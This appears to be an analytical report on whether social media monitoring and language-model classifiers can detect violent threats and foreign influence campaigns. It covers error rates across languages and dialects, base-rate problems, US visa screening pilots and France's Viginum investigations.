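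Someone can also be completely fused with a church and never threaten anyone, and the 2025 paper warns against mistaking high fusion for imminent violence.

The researchers also ran the software on 18 manifestos and similar texts, most by people who carried out attacks. They expected writers with a personal grievance to show less fusion than ideological ones, but the two groups scored about the same. Wright, Lane and Shults concluded that two forms of fusion lead to violence. This explanation may be right, but they reached it after their prediction had failed, and only four of the texts were by people with a personal grievance. The comparison included no posts by ordinary people, so it cannot show that the software distinguishes attackers from other people.

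The 2026 paper repeats a claim that the method improved the prediction of violence risk by more than 240%. The figure comes from a test in which software sorted passages from 15 manifestos into violent, extreme and moderate. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.18 to 0.62. But a program would score 0.18 by giving every passage the same label. Training a better classifier on the older measures had already raised the score to 0.53, so the fusion measures added only 0.09. Passages from the same manifesto could also appear in both the training and test sets, as with the QinetiQ speakers.

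### Language models that read context

A language model can avoid some of these mistakes because it can take in the context of a post. If someone posts "I shot the sheriff" with a photograph of a karaoke screen, a good model will recognise the song.

*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared a word-count classifier with several language models. On sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the word-count classifier was 89.7% accurate and the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was 93.2% accurate. Only 11% of the sentences were hateful, so a program that labelled everything harmless would have been 89% accurate. F1 scores, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, show the difference better. The word-count classifier scored 0.56 and the language model 0.82. On tweets where much of the hatred was only implied,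 the same model's accuracy fell to 75.7% and its F1 score to 0.48.

Nge and colleagues also report 98.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.982 on Stormfront for word counts after they added altered copies of the training sentences. These figures are suspicious because, if 11% of the test sentences had been hateful, the F1 score could have been at most about 0.96 at that accuracy. The altered copies may have got into the test data.

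Slang is a harder problem for an agency, because extremist groups invent words partly to keep outsiders from understanding them. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on the vocabulary of Stormfront and of Incels, a misogynist forum. One model correctly explained a post advising someone to "gymcel to looksmaxx" as advice to exercise in order to look better. But it misinterpreted a post about a film in which some people were "roping" and others "going ER", explaining "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as extreme distress. On Incels, "roping" means suicide, and "going ER", named after the killer Elliot Rodger, means mass murder directed at women. An agency using this model could have missed a real threat in the same words. Even if a model interpreted the slang correctly, it would also have to identify the post as a description of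 a film.

The model did much better with context. Given only a word and a general description of in-group language, it correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms. With full instructions and ten posts using the word, it got 90.3% right. For Stormfront, which relies more on acronyms and symbols, it reached 73.5%. Examples can also mislead the model. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic joke, but all ten posts it received were about helicopters. In a few cases the model refused to define a word because it was hateful, mostly when the researchers had not explained their purpose.

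When the models had to decide whether a word was in-group language at all, the best F1 scores were 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. The models dated from 2024, and an agency using one of the much stronger models of late 2026 would probably do better.

Judging how radical a post is may be harder than decoding it. Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, collected radical posts in English, French and Arabic and found that annotators disagreed about the labels. De Kock and colleagues trained classifiers on these posts. Their best F1 scores in English were 0.62 for sorting posts into six levels, from neutral to calling for action against others, and 0.69 for rating how urgently somebody should intervene. A better model can't fully solve the problem if trained people disagree about the right answer.

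Other tests look closer to an agency's task but are less informative than they seem. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) reports that open models performed consistently even when threats were extremely rare in the data, which is useful because older classifiers often learn to ignore a rare category. According to Charles Darwin University's *Can ChatGPT flag potential terrorists?* (2024), researchers gave ChatGPT statements by four terrorists and asked about the statements' main themes. All four were known terrorists, so the exercise could not produce a false alarm. Awni Etaywe, who led the study, saw the models as useful for investigation but not as evidence.

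### Languages and dialects

Sabadin and colleagues ran the same kind of test in eleven languages. The table shows their results for a word list, a trained classifier and Qwen3Guard-8B, a language model built for safety checks. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmless lookalikes that the software flagged, and the second is the share of implied hate that it missed.

| Language | Word list | Trained classifier | Language model |
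|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% |
| Polish | 14% / 85% | 41% / 46% | 31% / 19% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% / 100% | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% |

The language model was clearly the best of the three in English and Polish, but it missed most of the hate in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The word list's entries were in the Hindi script, so it flagged nothing in Hindi and raised no false alarms. Comparing false alarms alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the word list treated Hindi speakers best.

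A larger model did not remove the gap. Across nine of the languages, the chance that Qwen3Guard ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one, which would be 0.5 by guessing, rose from 0.65 for the smallest version to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Sabadin and colleagues point out that such models were built to check requests to chatbots, not for this task. All the models tested were also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

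Arabic is a family of varieties, and people post in their own. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote about 24,000 safe and unsafe messages in standard Arabic and five dialects. A classifier trained on these messages to separate safe from unsafe had an overall F1 score of 0.95, but only 0.85 on Moroccan. The Moroccan score was 0.69 when the task was to identify the type of harm. The researchers suggest this is because Moroccan differs more from the other varieties and had fewer training examples. The second reason is doubtful, because Algerian had even fewer examples and scored 0.95 on separating safe from unsafe messages.

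General-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored only 0.70 to 0.74, much worse than the trained classifier, even with worked examples in their instructions. This suggests that an agency monitoring Moroccan posts would do better to collect and label Moroccan examples than to rely on a small general model. However, people wrote these messages for a test, and real posts are messier.

Software can also misread some speakers of a language more often than others. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied how software scores emotion in African American English. They took 875 tweets from Los Angeles and had African American speakers of the dialect judge the ones that used it heavily. SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. "You're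 a fool" may be an insult in one community and friendly teasing in another. The exact figures are uncertain because the tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and only three people judged the tweets in the dialect. But earlier research that Sabadin and colleagues summarise found the same tendency in several collections of tweets, where those in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled "offensive".

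These errors matter for monitoring because they fall repeatedly on the same people. In the full set of 2.7 million tweets, Dorn and colleagues found that SpanEmo predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents. An agency that used anger as a warning sign would have its analysts examine posts from those neighbourhoods more often, regardless of what people there were saying.

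None of these tests covers Slovak. The closest language in Sabadin and colleagues' test is Polish, in which every system did worse than native speakers. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested four commercial models on Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments, and found failures on slang, sarcasm and mixed scripts. A Slovak agency would have to test its software on Slovak posts to learn how often the software was wrong.

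### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a country has 10 million social media users, 100 of whom are planning attacks, and software flags 97% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 97 attackers and about 100,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in 1,030 would be an attacker. This share is so small because attackers have a low base rate, meaning they are rare in the population. The same effect made a fairly accurate bot detector mislabel hundreds of people as bots, although bots are far more common than attackers.

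| People searched | Attackers among them | False positive rate | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million users | 100 | 5% | 97 | about 500,000 | 0.02% |
| 10 million users | 100 | 1% | 97 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 million users | 100 | 0.01% | 97 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 suspects | 10 | 1% | about 10 | about 10 | about 50% |

The first row uses the rates that Lane and colleagues reported for terrorist quotations. Those rates apply to single quotations, but real users post more than once. If each harmless post has a 1% chance of setting off an alert, and the errors are independent, someone who writes 100 harmless posts has a 63% chance of setting off at least one. A system that flags people after a single alert would therefore soon flag most people who post regularly.

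Extremist writing is more common than attackers are, but still too rare for software to flag it reliably. *Beyond the pale* (2026) estimates that about one in 2,000 documents in a sample of training data for language models was extremist. This is a lower bound, and the rate for posts may differ. If it were similar, only about 1% of the posts flagged by software with 97% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would be extremist. Most of the people the software correctly identified would hold extreme opinions but have no plan to hurt anybody.

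A false positive rate of 0.01% would help a great deal, but testers would have to show that the software achieves it. Lane and colleagues had 811 non-terrorist quotations, which is too few to show this, because a single mistake among them is a rate of 0.12%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless examples without one false alarm. Those examples would also have to resemble what the agency's targets and their neighbours post. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more attackers as well, so the 97% in the third row is generous.

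The last row shows why targeted monitoring is so much easier to defend. The agency has already used other information, perhaps a tip from a relative, to find a group in which one person in 100 is dangerous, so the software only has to narrow that group down. But even here the estimate of 50% precision may be too high, because people under suspicion probably write more violent things than the average user. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless suspects, precision would fall to about 9%.

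### Ranking, second checks and human review

Defenders of monitoring can answer that no sensible agency would send police to 100,000 homes. The software would rank people, and analysts would start with those ranked highest. In the example, attackers are 97 times as common in the flagged group as in the general population, which is a real gain for an agency that has to choose whom to examine first.

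The value of a ranking depends on whether the attackers are near the top. If they were scattered at random among the 100,000 flagged people, an analyst who checked the first 1,000 would expect to find one. The QinetiQ results suggest that ranking attackers near the top is difficult. To catch all 28 terrorist quotations, the software had to flag 10% of the other quotations, so at least one terrorist quotation ranked below about 80 that were not terrorist. If software ranked a country of 10 million people equally well, at least one attacker would rank below about a million people who were not attackers.

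A second check can remove many false alarms. If another classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 94 attackers and 1,000 other people would pass both, and precision would rise from 0.1% to about 9%. But two classifiers that read the same post are unlikely to be independent. If one wrongly flags a song lyric, the other may well flag it too, particularly if both learned from similar data. Different evidence, such as a recent attempt to buy explosives, would be a much better second check, but to get it the agency would have to look into the private lives of 100,000 people, nearly all of them innocent.

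Human reviewers can use common sense and local knowledge, as the analyst did who recognised the student's graffiti slang, but they are slow. At five minutes an alert, 100,000 alerts would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five people working full time for a year. If the reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent people and recognised 90% of the attackers, they would pass on 87 attackers and about 1,000 others, so about one in 12 of the people passed on would be an attacker. That might justify a discreet further enquiry, but it would be a poor basis for an arrest.

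Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the software. Dorn and colleagues found that swearing swayed both the models and people who did not speak African American English more than it swayed speakers of the dialect. In Sabadin and colleagues' French data, native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless lookalikes as hateful. Telling reviewers a tweet's likely dialect can help, since earlier research found that this made annotators significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive.

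Some researchers would give software a larger role because people are inconsistent. The Riedman Report, a newsletter on risk and school security, describes a study in which language models and people rated threats against schools. The models' scores varied less, while personal experience and assumptions influenced the human raters. The study suggests that a model could be the only assessor in schools without trained staff. Consistency is a weak reason for this, because a model can make the same mistake every time. To justify using the model alone, researchers would need to know which threats were serious and whether the model had picked them out.

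Human review protects people only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the software. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias, and have found it among pilots and doctors. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often analysts who review social media alerts accept a wrong one. Analysts may be reluctant to dismiss alerts because clearing someone who later attacks could lead to an inquiry, while hardly anyone will notice an unnecessary file on a harmless person. But an analyst who sees a thousand false alarms for each real threat may also get used to dismissing alerts, and dismiss the real one too.

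Even when a reviewer takes an alert seriously, the organisation may not act on it. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* discusses the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI's safety team had recommended alerting the police about the attacker's use of its chatbot, but the company did not do so.

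## Has monitoring helped to prevent violence?

An agency that credits monitoring with preventing an attack has to show that an attack was coming, that officials discovered it through a post, and that they would not have found it anyway. If the attacker's sister phoned the police the same week, the post made little difference. Monitoring also takes staff time. An agency that stops one attack by investigating 50,000 harmless people might have stopped two if the same staff had spent more time on its existing suspects.

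A government could measure some of this. In visa screening, for example, two teams of officers could decide the same applications, one with the applicants' social media posts and one without. The government could then count how often the posts improved a decision. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

Secrecy makes it hard to prove that monitoring has succeeded or failed. Agencies hide successes to protect their methods, and they have reasons to hide failures too. They choose which cases to announce, and outsiders usually can't check them. In 2013, US officials credited two National Security Agency programmes with helping to disrupt 54 plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog whose members could read the classified files, later reviewed both programmes. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the first, the bulk collection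 of telephone records, had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It judged the second, which targets particular foreigners' communications, to be valuable. Neither programme was social media monitoring, but the reviews show that people with security clearance can test such claims and may confirm some of them.

### The American screening pilots

Much of the public evidence on social media screening comes from US immigration. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The wife had come to the country on a fiancé(e) visa, and early news reports claimed that she had openly supported jihad on social media. Twenty-five senators wrote to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asking it to expand its social media checks, according to *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017), a report by the department's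 inspector general. A day after the senators wrote, the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the couple had expressed support for jihad in private messages, which a check of public posts would have missed.

The job went to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides applications to stay in the country. It had run small trials since 2014 and now added more. For people who had entered on fiancé(e) visas and wanted to stay permanently, staff tried searching social media by hand, using a commercial program whose scores flagged cases for human review, and using another that filtered posts by place and keyword. USCIS (2020) released documents describing these trials to the American Civil Liberties Union but blacked out the results.

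To screen refugees, USCIS first used a commercial search tool and manual checks. In April 2016 it asked some applicants to volunteer their user names and ran these through a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The tool sometimes returned accounts that did not match the applicants, so officers had to check the results. USCIS concluded that the tool was not viable and that people were better at finding the right accounts.

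Language was part of the difficulty. The Daily Beast's *Obama Team Did Some ‘Extreme Vetting’ of Muslims Before Trump*, which draws on internal USCIS papers, reports that the trials showed it was better to search in the applicant's own language, since Arabic has a single spelling for the name Mohammed, while English texts use dozens of different ones. Facebook's technical restrictions also kept every commercial tool that USCIS tested from extracting much useful information.

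### What the screeners found

In December 2016, DHS summed up the refugee pilots in a briefing for the incoming Trump administration. The Brennan Center, which campaigns against this kind of screening, quotes the briefing in a letter to the White House budget office (Brennan Center 2025). In three of the four pilots, the accounts "did not yield clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for applicants whom other checks had flagged as possible threats. In the fourth, the screeners found no derogatory information about anyone. In the briefing, DHS called mass screening a poor use of resources because it took officers away from the more targeted vetting they were well trained to do.

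The work was also expensive. The Daily Beast reports that USCIS had 20 full-time staff assigned to it in 2016, at about $3 million a year. Staff time came to about $48.70 per refugee application, nearly three times the figure for an FBI name or fingerprint check. Somebody has to read a person's posts and decide whether they matter, which takes more judgment than checking for a criminal record. In 2025, DHS proposed collecting the account names of 3.5 million people a year. Screening them all at the same rate would cost about $169 million a year.

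USCIS expanded the screening anyway. In April 2016, Taylor and Rodríguez (2016), in *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Refugee Social Media Vetting Expansion*, told the secretary of homeland security that the screening would cover more refugees. A USCIS tally in the same court file lists 17 checks that found derogatory information, 8 that may have and 2,474 that did not. At most about 1% of the checks therefore found anything derogatory. The tally does not identify the group screened or the pilot.

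Most of the 17 may not have involved a security threat. In guidance drafted in 2017, USCIS counted many things as potentially derogatory, including signs of marriage fraud, a user name that referred to violence, and support for a close relative's illicit activity. USCIS also warned officers that they might struggle to tell who owned an account or whether a post was sarcastic.

According to the papers that The Daily Beast obtained, no USCIS refusal had rested only or mainly on social media by November 2016, though in a few cases the posts had given officers questions to pursue. The lack of such refusals is weaker evidence that monitoring failed than it appears. The 2017 guidance told officers to use posts to prepare questions and test an applicant's story, and generally not to base a decision on posts alone. If officers already worked this way in 2016, a useful post would have led to a better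 interview, and any refusal would have rested on the applicant's answers.

### Why the pilots could not settle the question

Attackers are so rare among foreign visitors that a pilot of this size had almost no chance of including one. The Atlantic cites a calculation by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that between 2002 and 2016 the United States let in one deadly terrorist for every 379 million times it authorised entry. At that rate, the chance that 2,499 checks would include even one such person is about 1 in 150,000, so the pilot could have found no attackers even if the software or officers were excellent at spotting them.

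The result for applicants whom other checks had flagged is more informative, because real threats should have been much more common among them. If their posts added nothing, screening everyone else's seems unlikely to help. But the strength of this evidence depends on how many such applicants there were and whether any of them was dangerous. If none was, finding nothing in their accounts was the correct result.

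More fundamentally, DHS OIG found that the pilots had no criteria for success. In the first refugee pilot it reviewed, USCIS counted how many applicants had social media accounts without first deciding what number would make the method worthwhile. USCIS rejected the DARPA tool because of its low "match confidence" but had never set an acceptable level. For a separate pilot that began in August 2016, ICE listed things to measure but had no plan for using the measurements to judge whether the pilot worked.

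DHS accepted the inspector general's recommendation to set clear objectives and standards, but said in its defence that neither the government nor private companies had been capable of large-scale screening when the work began. This is plausible, and if so, the pilots were partly testing immature tools. They also screened refugees and fiancé(e)s, most of whom were not suspected of anything, so they show little about how useful posts are to a detective with a named suspect.

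Doubts about mass screening extended beyond civil liberties groups. In *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting*, Inserra (2017) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, judged that such screening would probably have little value and would use resources better spent elsewhere in counterterrorism.

### Later reviews

In October 2017 the privacy office of the Department of Homeland Security reviewed social media checks on people who travel to the United States without a visa. According to the Brennan Center, the office found that the department had a few success stories but no reliable data. It recommended proper metrics, such as how often posts were inaccurate or contradicted what the traveller had written on the application.

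In 2019 the State Department began requiring almost all visa applicants to list the social media account names they had used in the previous five years. Two years later, the National Counterterrorism Center, the government's hub for intelligence on terrorism, assessed what these names had added to its screening. It found "very little impact on improving the screening accuracy of relevant systems", according to emails described in Knight Institute's *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles*. This is better evidence than the pilots provide, because it came from a working programme. The assessment also used the centre's own screening metrics, as a document listed in Knight Institute's *The Biden administration’s review of the use of social media identifiers* shows.

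One official worried that the wording would reflect badly on the usefulness of account names, and noted that campaign groups planned to obtain the report. The officials then discussed "recrafting the language". The government finished its full review in October 2021 but refused to release it, so outsiders cannot see whether other agencies had better results. In April 2021 the White House budget office had also rejected a DHS plan to add similar questions to immigration forms, partly because DHS had not shown that the answers would be of practical use.

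The screening has kept growing without a published evaluation that supports it. The Brennan Center wrote in October 2025 that DHS had given even less justification for its new plan than for the one that failed in 2021. In August 2026, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026) covered a report that the State Department would extend its checks to foreign journalists. Officials now also search applicants' posts for "anti-American" views, which serves a different purpose from stopping attacks.

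All of these assessments predate current language models. A model can read an Arabic post for a fraction of a cent, and software has become much better at identifying who owns an account. A new pilot would therefore be cheaper and probably match more applicants to the right accounts. It would still find nothing on applicants who had posted nothing relevant or who, like the San Bernardino couple, had made relevant statements only in private messages.

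### How often attackers reveal their plans

Many attackers tell somebody about their plans, which gives monitoring a better chance with them than with visa applicants in general. Several studies have searched attackers' pasts for such disclosures, known as leakage.

| Group studied | Finding |
|---|---|
| 63 active shooters in the US (FBI, 2018) | 56% had leaked their intent |
| 170 people who committed mass public shootings in the US, 1966–2019 (Peterson, Densley and others, 2021) | 46% had leaked their plans |
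| 119 lone-actor terrorists (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) | In 64% of cases, family or friends knew of the intent because the attacker had told them |
| 37 attacks on US schools, 1974–2000 (Secret Service and Department of Education, 2002) | In 81%, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning it |

These figures show how often attackers told anyone at all, and many of the attacks happened before social media existed. The share who post a plan where a stranger or a program could read it must be smaller. A friend who hears of the plan is also much better placed than an agency reading posts, because the friend knows the speaker's name, can often tell a joke from a threat, and may know whether there is a gun in the house. So the research supports making it easy to report concerns at least as much as it supports monitoring.

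The studies also start with people who attacked, so they cannot show how many others said the same things but never attacked. That number largely determines how many of an agency's alerts would be false. Sarah Desmarais, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, told The Daily Beast that a turning point, such as a new desire for vengeance, might be visible in what people talk about online. But a 2017 study she led found almost no research on what distinguishes potential terrorists from other people.

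### Attacks that somebody stopped

The case of Richard Holzer, a white supremacist in Pueblo, Colorado, is one of the clearest in which officials seem to have noticed the threat first. In 2019 Holzer came to the FBI's attention by promoting racist violence on Facebook, and an FBI employee contacted him under a false identity. Holzer said he wanted to destroy a local synagogue. Undercover agents supplied fake bombs and arrested him, and a court later sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison. Without the Facebook posts, the FBI might never have heard of him. But it is less clear that he would have carried out an attack without the agents, since he got his explosives from them.

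The plot to kidnap Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, also began online. The FBI said it learned through social media in early 2020 of a group discussing the violent overthrow of state governments. But much of the case came from Dan Chappel, an army veteran who had joined a militia he found on Facebook. When its members talked about killing police officers, he reported them and then became an informant. Prosecutors charged 14 men. Nine pleaded guilty or were convicted, and five were acquitted. Defence lawyers argued that informants and agents had driven the plot. Chappel, a member of the public, recognised the danger from inside the group, which a scan of public posts could not have done.

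Members of the public are also central to preventing school attacks. In 2021 the US Secret Service published a study of 67 averted plots against American schools. Most often, other students had seen or heard something about the plan, and the information reached an adult who acted on it. Some of the plotters' remarks were on social media, but classmates were usually the first to notice them.

In other cases, it is unclear whether social media monitoring prevented violence. In August 2024, Austrian police arrested a 19-year-old who had sworn allegiance to Islamic State online and was planning to attack a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna. The CIA's deputy director said that his agency had supplied information that helped. He did not explain how the CIA got it, so it could have come from social media monitoring, intercepted messages or an informant. In May 2025, Brazilian authorities said they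 had prevented a bombing at a Lady Gaga concert in Rio de Janeiro. A tip from police intelligence had led a justice ministry laboratory to online groups that were recruiting teenagers. The police made two arrests, one for illegal possession of a weapon and the other for child abuse images, but neither arrest shows how close anyone was to building a bomb.

The public record does not show software identifying an unknown attacker from the general population in any of these cases. Officers noticed a suspicious account, or people reported someone they had met. Agencies may have better examples that they have not published, but they have good reason to publicise such a success, at least in outline, so their silence is some evidence that they do not.

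### Warnings that did not lead to action

Agencies can also fail to prevent an attack after receiving a warning. In September 2017, a YouTube user commented that he was going to be "a professional school shooter". The owner of the channel reported it to the FBI, which failed to identify the author even though the account used his real name, Nikolas Cruz. In January 2018, a woman who knew Cruz told the FBI's tip line that he had guns and might attack a school. Staff never passed her information to the Miami office, and five weeks later he killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Better software might have linked the comment to Cruz, but the FBI could have followed up the woman's call without it.

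The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is the best-known failure of this kind. Supporters of Donald Trump broke into the building to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat, and many had discussed it openly for weeks. *Planned in Plain Sight*, a 2023 report by Senate Democrats, describes a tip to the FBI in December 2020 that the Proud Boys, a far-right group, planned to kill people. Parler, a platform popular with Trump's supporters, forwarded posts to the FBI, including one in which a user wrote that nobody should be surprised if they took the Capitol. Staff at the DHS intelligence office saw people sharing maps of the building, but the office issued no intelligence bulletin about the threat before the attack.

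Part of the problem was in collecting posts, because the FBI had changed its monitoring contractor only days before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. But the agencies already had enough material to justify a stronger warning. On 3 January the Capitol Police's own intelligence unit wrote that Congress itself was the target. On 5 January the FBI's office in Norfolk, Virginia, circulated a report of an online discussion in which people urged each other to come ready for war. The report reached the Capitol Police that evening, but its chief, Steven Sund, later testified that he had not seen it.

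The DHS staff who read the posts had reasons to hesitate. Threats against politicians were common that winter, and some staff later told the inspector general they had taken talk of storming the Capitol for hyperbole. Others were wary because their office had drawn heavy criticism in 2020 for compiling intelligence reports on journalists during the protests in Portland, Oregon. Collecting more posts of the same kind would not have removed either reason for hesitating.

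However, thousands of people were naming the same building and the same day, so the sensible response was to put more officers and better barriers around the building. This did not require working out which of those people were serious, or opening a file on any of them. A false alarm would have cost some overtime pay.

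## Has monitoring helped against foreign influence campaigns?

A covert influence campaign has to publish constantly to reach people, whereas an attacker may write one revealing post, or none. The campaign also usually needs many accounts and websites to look popular, and each can leave a trace, such as a registration date, a server address or a reused photograph. An agency can be wrong about some of the accounts and still identify the network correctly.

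An agency can also respond to an influence campaign differently from a terrorist threat, by simply publishing what it has found so that voters distrust the accounts and platforms remove them. Outsiders can then check the evidence, which they can seldom do in a terrorism case.

Finding a campaign does not prove that a particular country ran it or that it worked, though politicians often talk as if it does. An agency can find a network of fake accounts without learning who pays for it, and even if it finds out, it may not know whether the campaign changed any voters' minds.

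France publishes more of its work on monitoring foreign influence campaigns than most countries do. Its monitoring unit, Viginum, was set up in 2021 and is part of the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. Viginum investigates using open sources and cannot order a platform to remove anything.

### How Viginum uncovered Rokh Solis

Before the French municipal elections of March 2026, Viginum found a campaign, which it named Rokh Solis, against the left-wing party La France Insoumise (LFI). Viginum's technical report starts with four websites that appeared between 9 and 19 February. One was supposedly the blog of a woman who accused LFI's candidate in Marseille of rape. Another posed as a voting guide for Muslims. It listed 108 left-wing candidates, most of them from LFI or backed by it, as sympathetic to demands such as a religious legal system.

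The sites used Cloudflare, a service that hides a website's real server. But blogs use automatic messages called "pingbacks" to notify each other of links, and a WordPress site's response to one can reveal its server's address. The blog and the voting guide had the same server address. The same author name appeared in the data attached to images on three of the four sites. Somebody had also uploaded a screenshot of the administrator's desktop, apparently by mistake, which showed the date in a format that is unusual in France.

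Viginum then examined the accounts that promoted the sites:

- On Facebook, 500 pages liked the blog's first post on the day it appeared. Many had no followers and described themselves as beauty pages.
- Just after midnight on 6 March, at least 21 accounts posted the same link under a post by LFI's candidate in Toulouse, all within about two minutes.
- On three of the campaign's Facebook pages, 138 accounts wrote 338 comments, and 48 of those accounts commented on at least two of the pages.
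- The blog's account on X had 416 followers, 403 of which dated from a single day.

Genuine campaigners also post at the same time as each other, but many accounts in this campaign had AI-generated portraits and some later changed their names, which is evidence of concealment.

The preparations had begun months earlier. Viginum found 39 Facebook accounts that shared the material in discussion groups, and 23 of them had joined the same right-wing group on 7 September 2025. The operators had also invented two opposing movements, each with its own website. One used the name of Forsane Alizza, a dissolved Islamist group, and praised the voting guide, while the other, a fake Catholic movement, warned people about it.

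### Who was behind it?

Viginum is confident that somebody abroad was involved, but less sure of its more specific conclusions. Some file names on the voting guide contained Hebrew characters, and the fake Catholic movement's TikTok account was located in Israel. Two of the supposedly French people on Facebook later changed their names and gave their locations as Tel Aviv and a nearby city. The operator could have planted these clues to blame Israel, but that seems less likely because it made many careless mistakes.

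Viginum is less sure which company was responsible, but thinks it was probably Blackcore, an Israeli business that offered influence services to governments. Blackcore's website referred to training for the Angolan government. Viginum had already found 48 fake accounts promoting that government or its ruling party, a few of which had interacted with accounts from the French campaign. Blackcore also claimed to have 1,600 fake profiles and to place them in Facebook groups, which was the method used in France. But Blackcore had technical links to several other Israeli firms, and Viginum could not work out exactly who had done what.

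It found no evidence of who had ordered the campaign. A foreign government, a private donor or somebody in France could have hired the operators, and voters would draw very different conclusions from each. Many readers would take a headline about "Israeli interference" to mean that a foreign government had hired them, though there was no evidence for this.

An early guess can also point to the wrong country. In October 2025, politicians and staff from Rassemblement National, a far-right party, received WhatsApp messages signed "Forsane Alizza". Atlantico, the news site that reported the messages, raised the possibility of a Russian operation, but Viginum's evidence connects the revived name to Rokh Solis.

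### Did exposure stop the campaign?

*Le Monde* revealed part of the campaign on 9 March, six days before the first round, and most of the central fake accounts disappeared within days. Publication had worked, but it also led to the loss of evidence, so Viginum had to leave the pages attacking LFI's candidate in Roubaix out of part of its analysis.

However, the campaign was already failing. Posts claiming that the Toulouse candidate was under investigation for assaulting a minor had received no reactions, and Viginum found only five shares of the voting guide on social media. Exposure may have prevented later growth, but it did not cause this lack of interest.

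Viginum identified three other campaigns around the same elections. Storm-1516, a Russian operation, copied the campaign website of a candidate for mayor of Paris and misrepresented his programme. Matriochka, which is pro-Russian, imitated news outlets such as BFM TV and *Le Monde*. Hydras Danbau, which was new to Viginum, used over 100 Facebook pages and 73 French-language websites to spread divisive material.

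Anne-Sophie Dhiver, Viginum's deputy head, told Pédech (*Ingérences numériques étrangères*, 2026) that none of the four campaigns had spread beyond its own accounts and sites, and that they were not the kind that would have changed what voters knew. She partly credited public exposure and cooperation with the platforms. Her account is broadly convincing but slightly overstates how contained the campaigns were, since Viginum's own report mentions that Sud Radio, a national station, had posted about the fake voting guide.

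One targeted candidate's campaign manager disagreed. She told Euronews (2026) that she was certain the posts had affected the second round. They had circulated for about four hours during the legal pause in campaigning before the vote, when a candidate can hardly reply, and she said thousands of people could have seen them. Neither she nor Dhiver had measured whether the posts changed anyone's vote.

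Some politicians went further than Viginum. In a debate two days after the second round, one speaker argued that the system had proved its effectiveness because attempts to delegitimise the vote had failed (Assemblée nationale, *Troisième séance du mardi 24 mars 2026*, 2026). That doesn't follow, because the attempts might have failed without it.

### A hundred operations and sixty-one posts

In October 2026, France's interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said that about a hundred foreign digital operations had targeted the 2027 presidential election since the summer. David (2026) reported the statement in *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères* for Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel, as senators examined a bill against foreign interference.

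The figure is hard to interpret because an operation can be very small. SGDSN's *Storm 1516* counts 77 operations by that network alone between August 2023 and March 2025, at least 20 of them aimed at elections. Some consisted of a single staged video and the accounts that spread it. A hundred operations could therefore come from a handful of groups. Some may not be political, since Dhiver said that foreigners who spread sensational content to earn advertising money often meet all the criteria for foreign interference.

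A count of operations also doesn't show how many people each one reached. The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a fake article connecting Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein received over a million views before its website closed later that day. That one story probably reached more people than all of Rokh Solis, but a count gives both the same weight.

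Viginum does this work with a small staff. In June, Paquette (2026) reported in *Ingérences étrangères* that it had 61 posts, an operating budget of €3.6 million (up from €2.5 million in 2025) and another €6 million for rent and salaries. It was to get six new posts and an extra €1 million, most of it for training and public education and some for AI tools to detect campaigns. Its director, Marc-Antoine Brillant, had told members of parliament that he did not necessarily need a lot more money, because a larger service might become rigid. He put the maximum at around 85 to 90 people.

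Despite Fabián and Mintal's worry that large countries have an advantage, Slovakia could probably afford such a unit. It would cost far less than a system that tried to assess every citizen's posts, and would need much less information about ordinary people.

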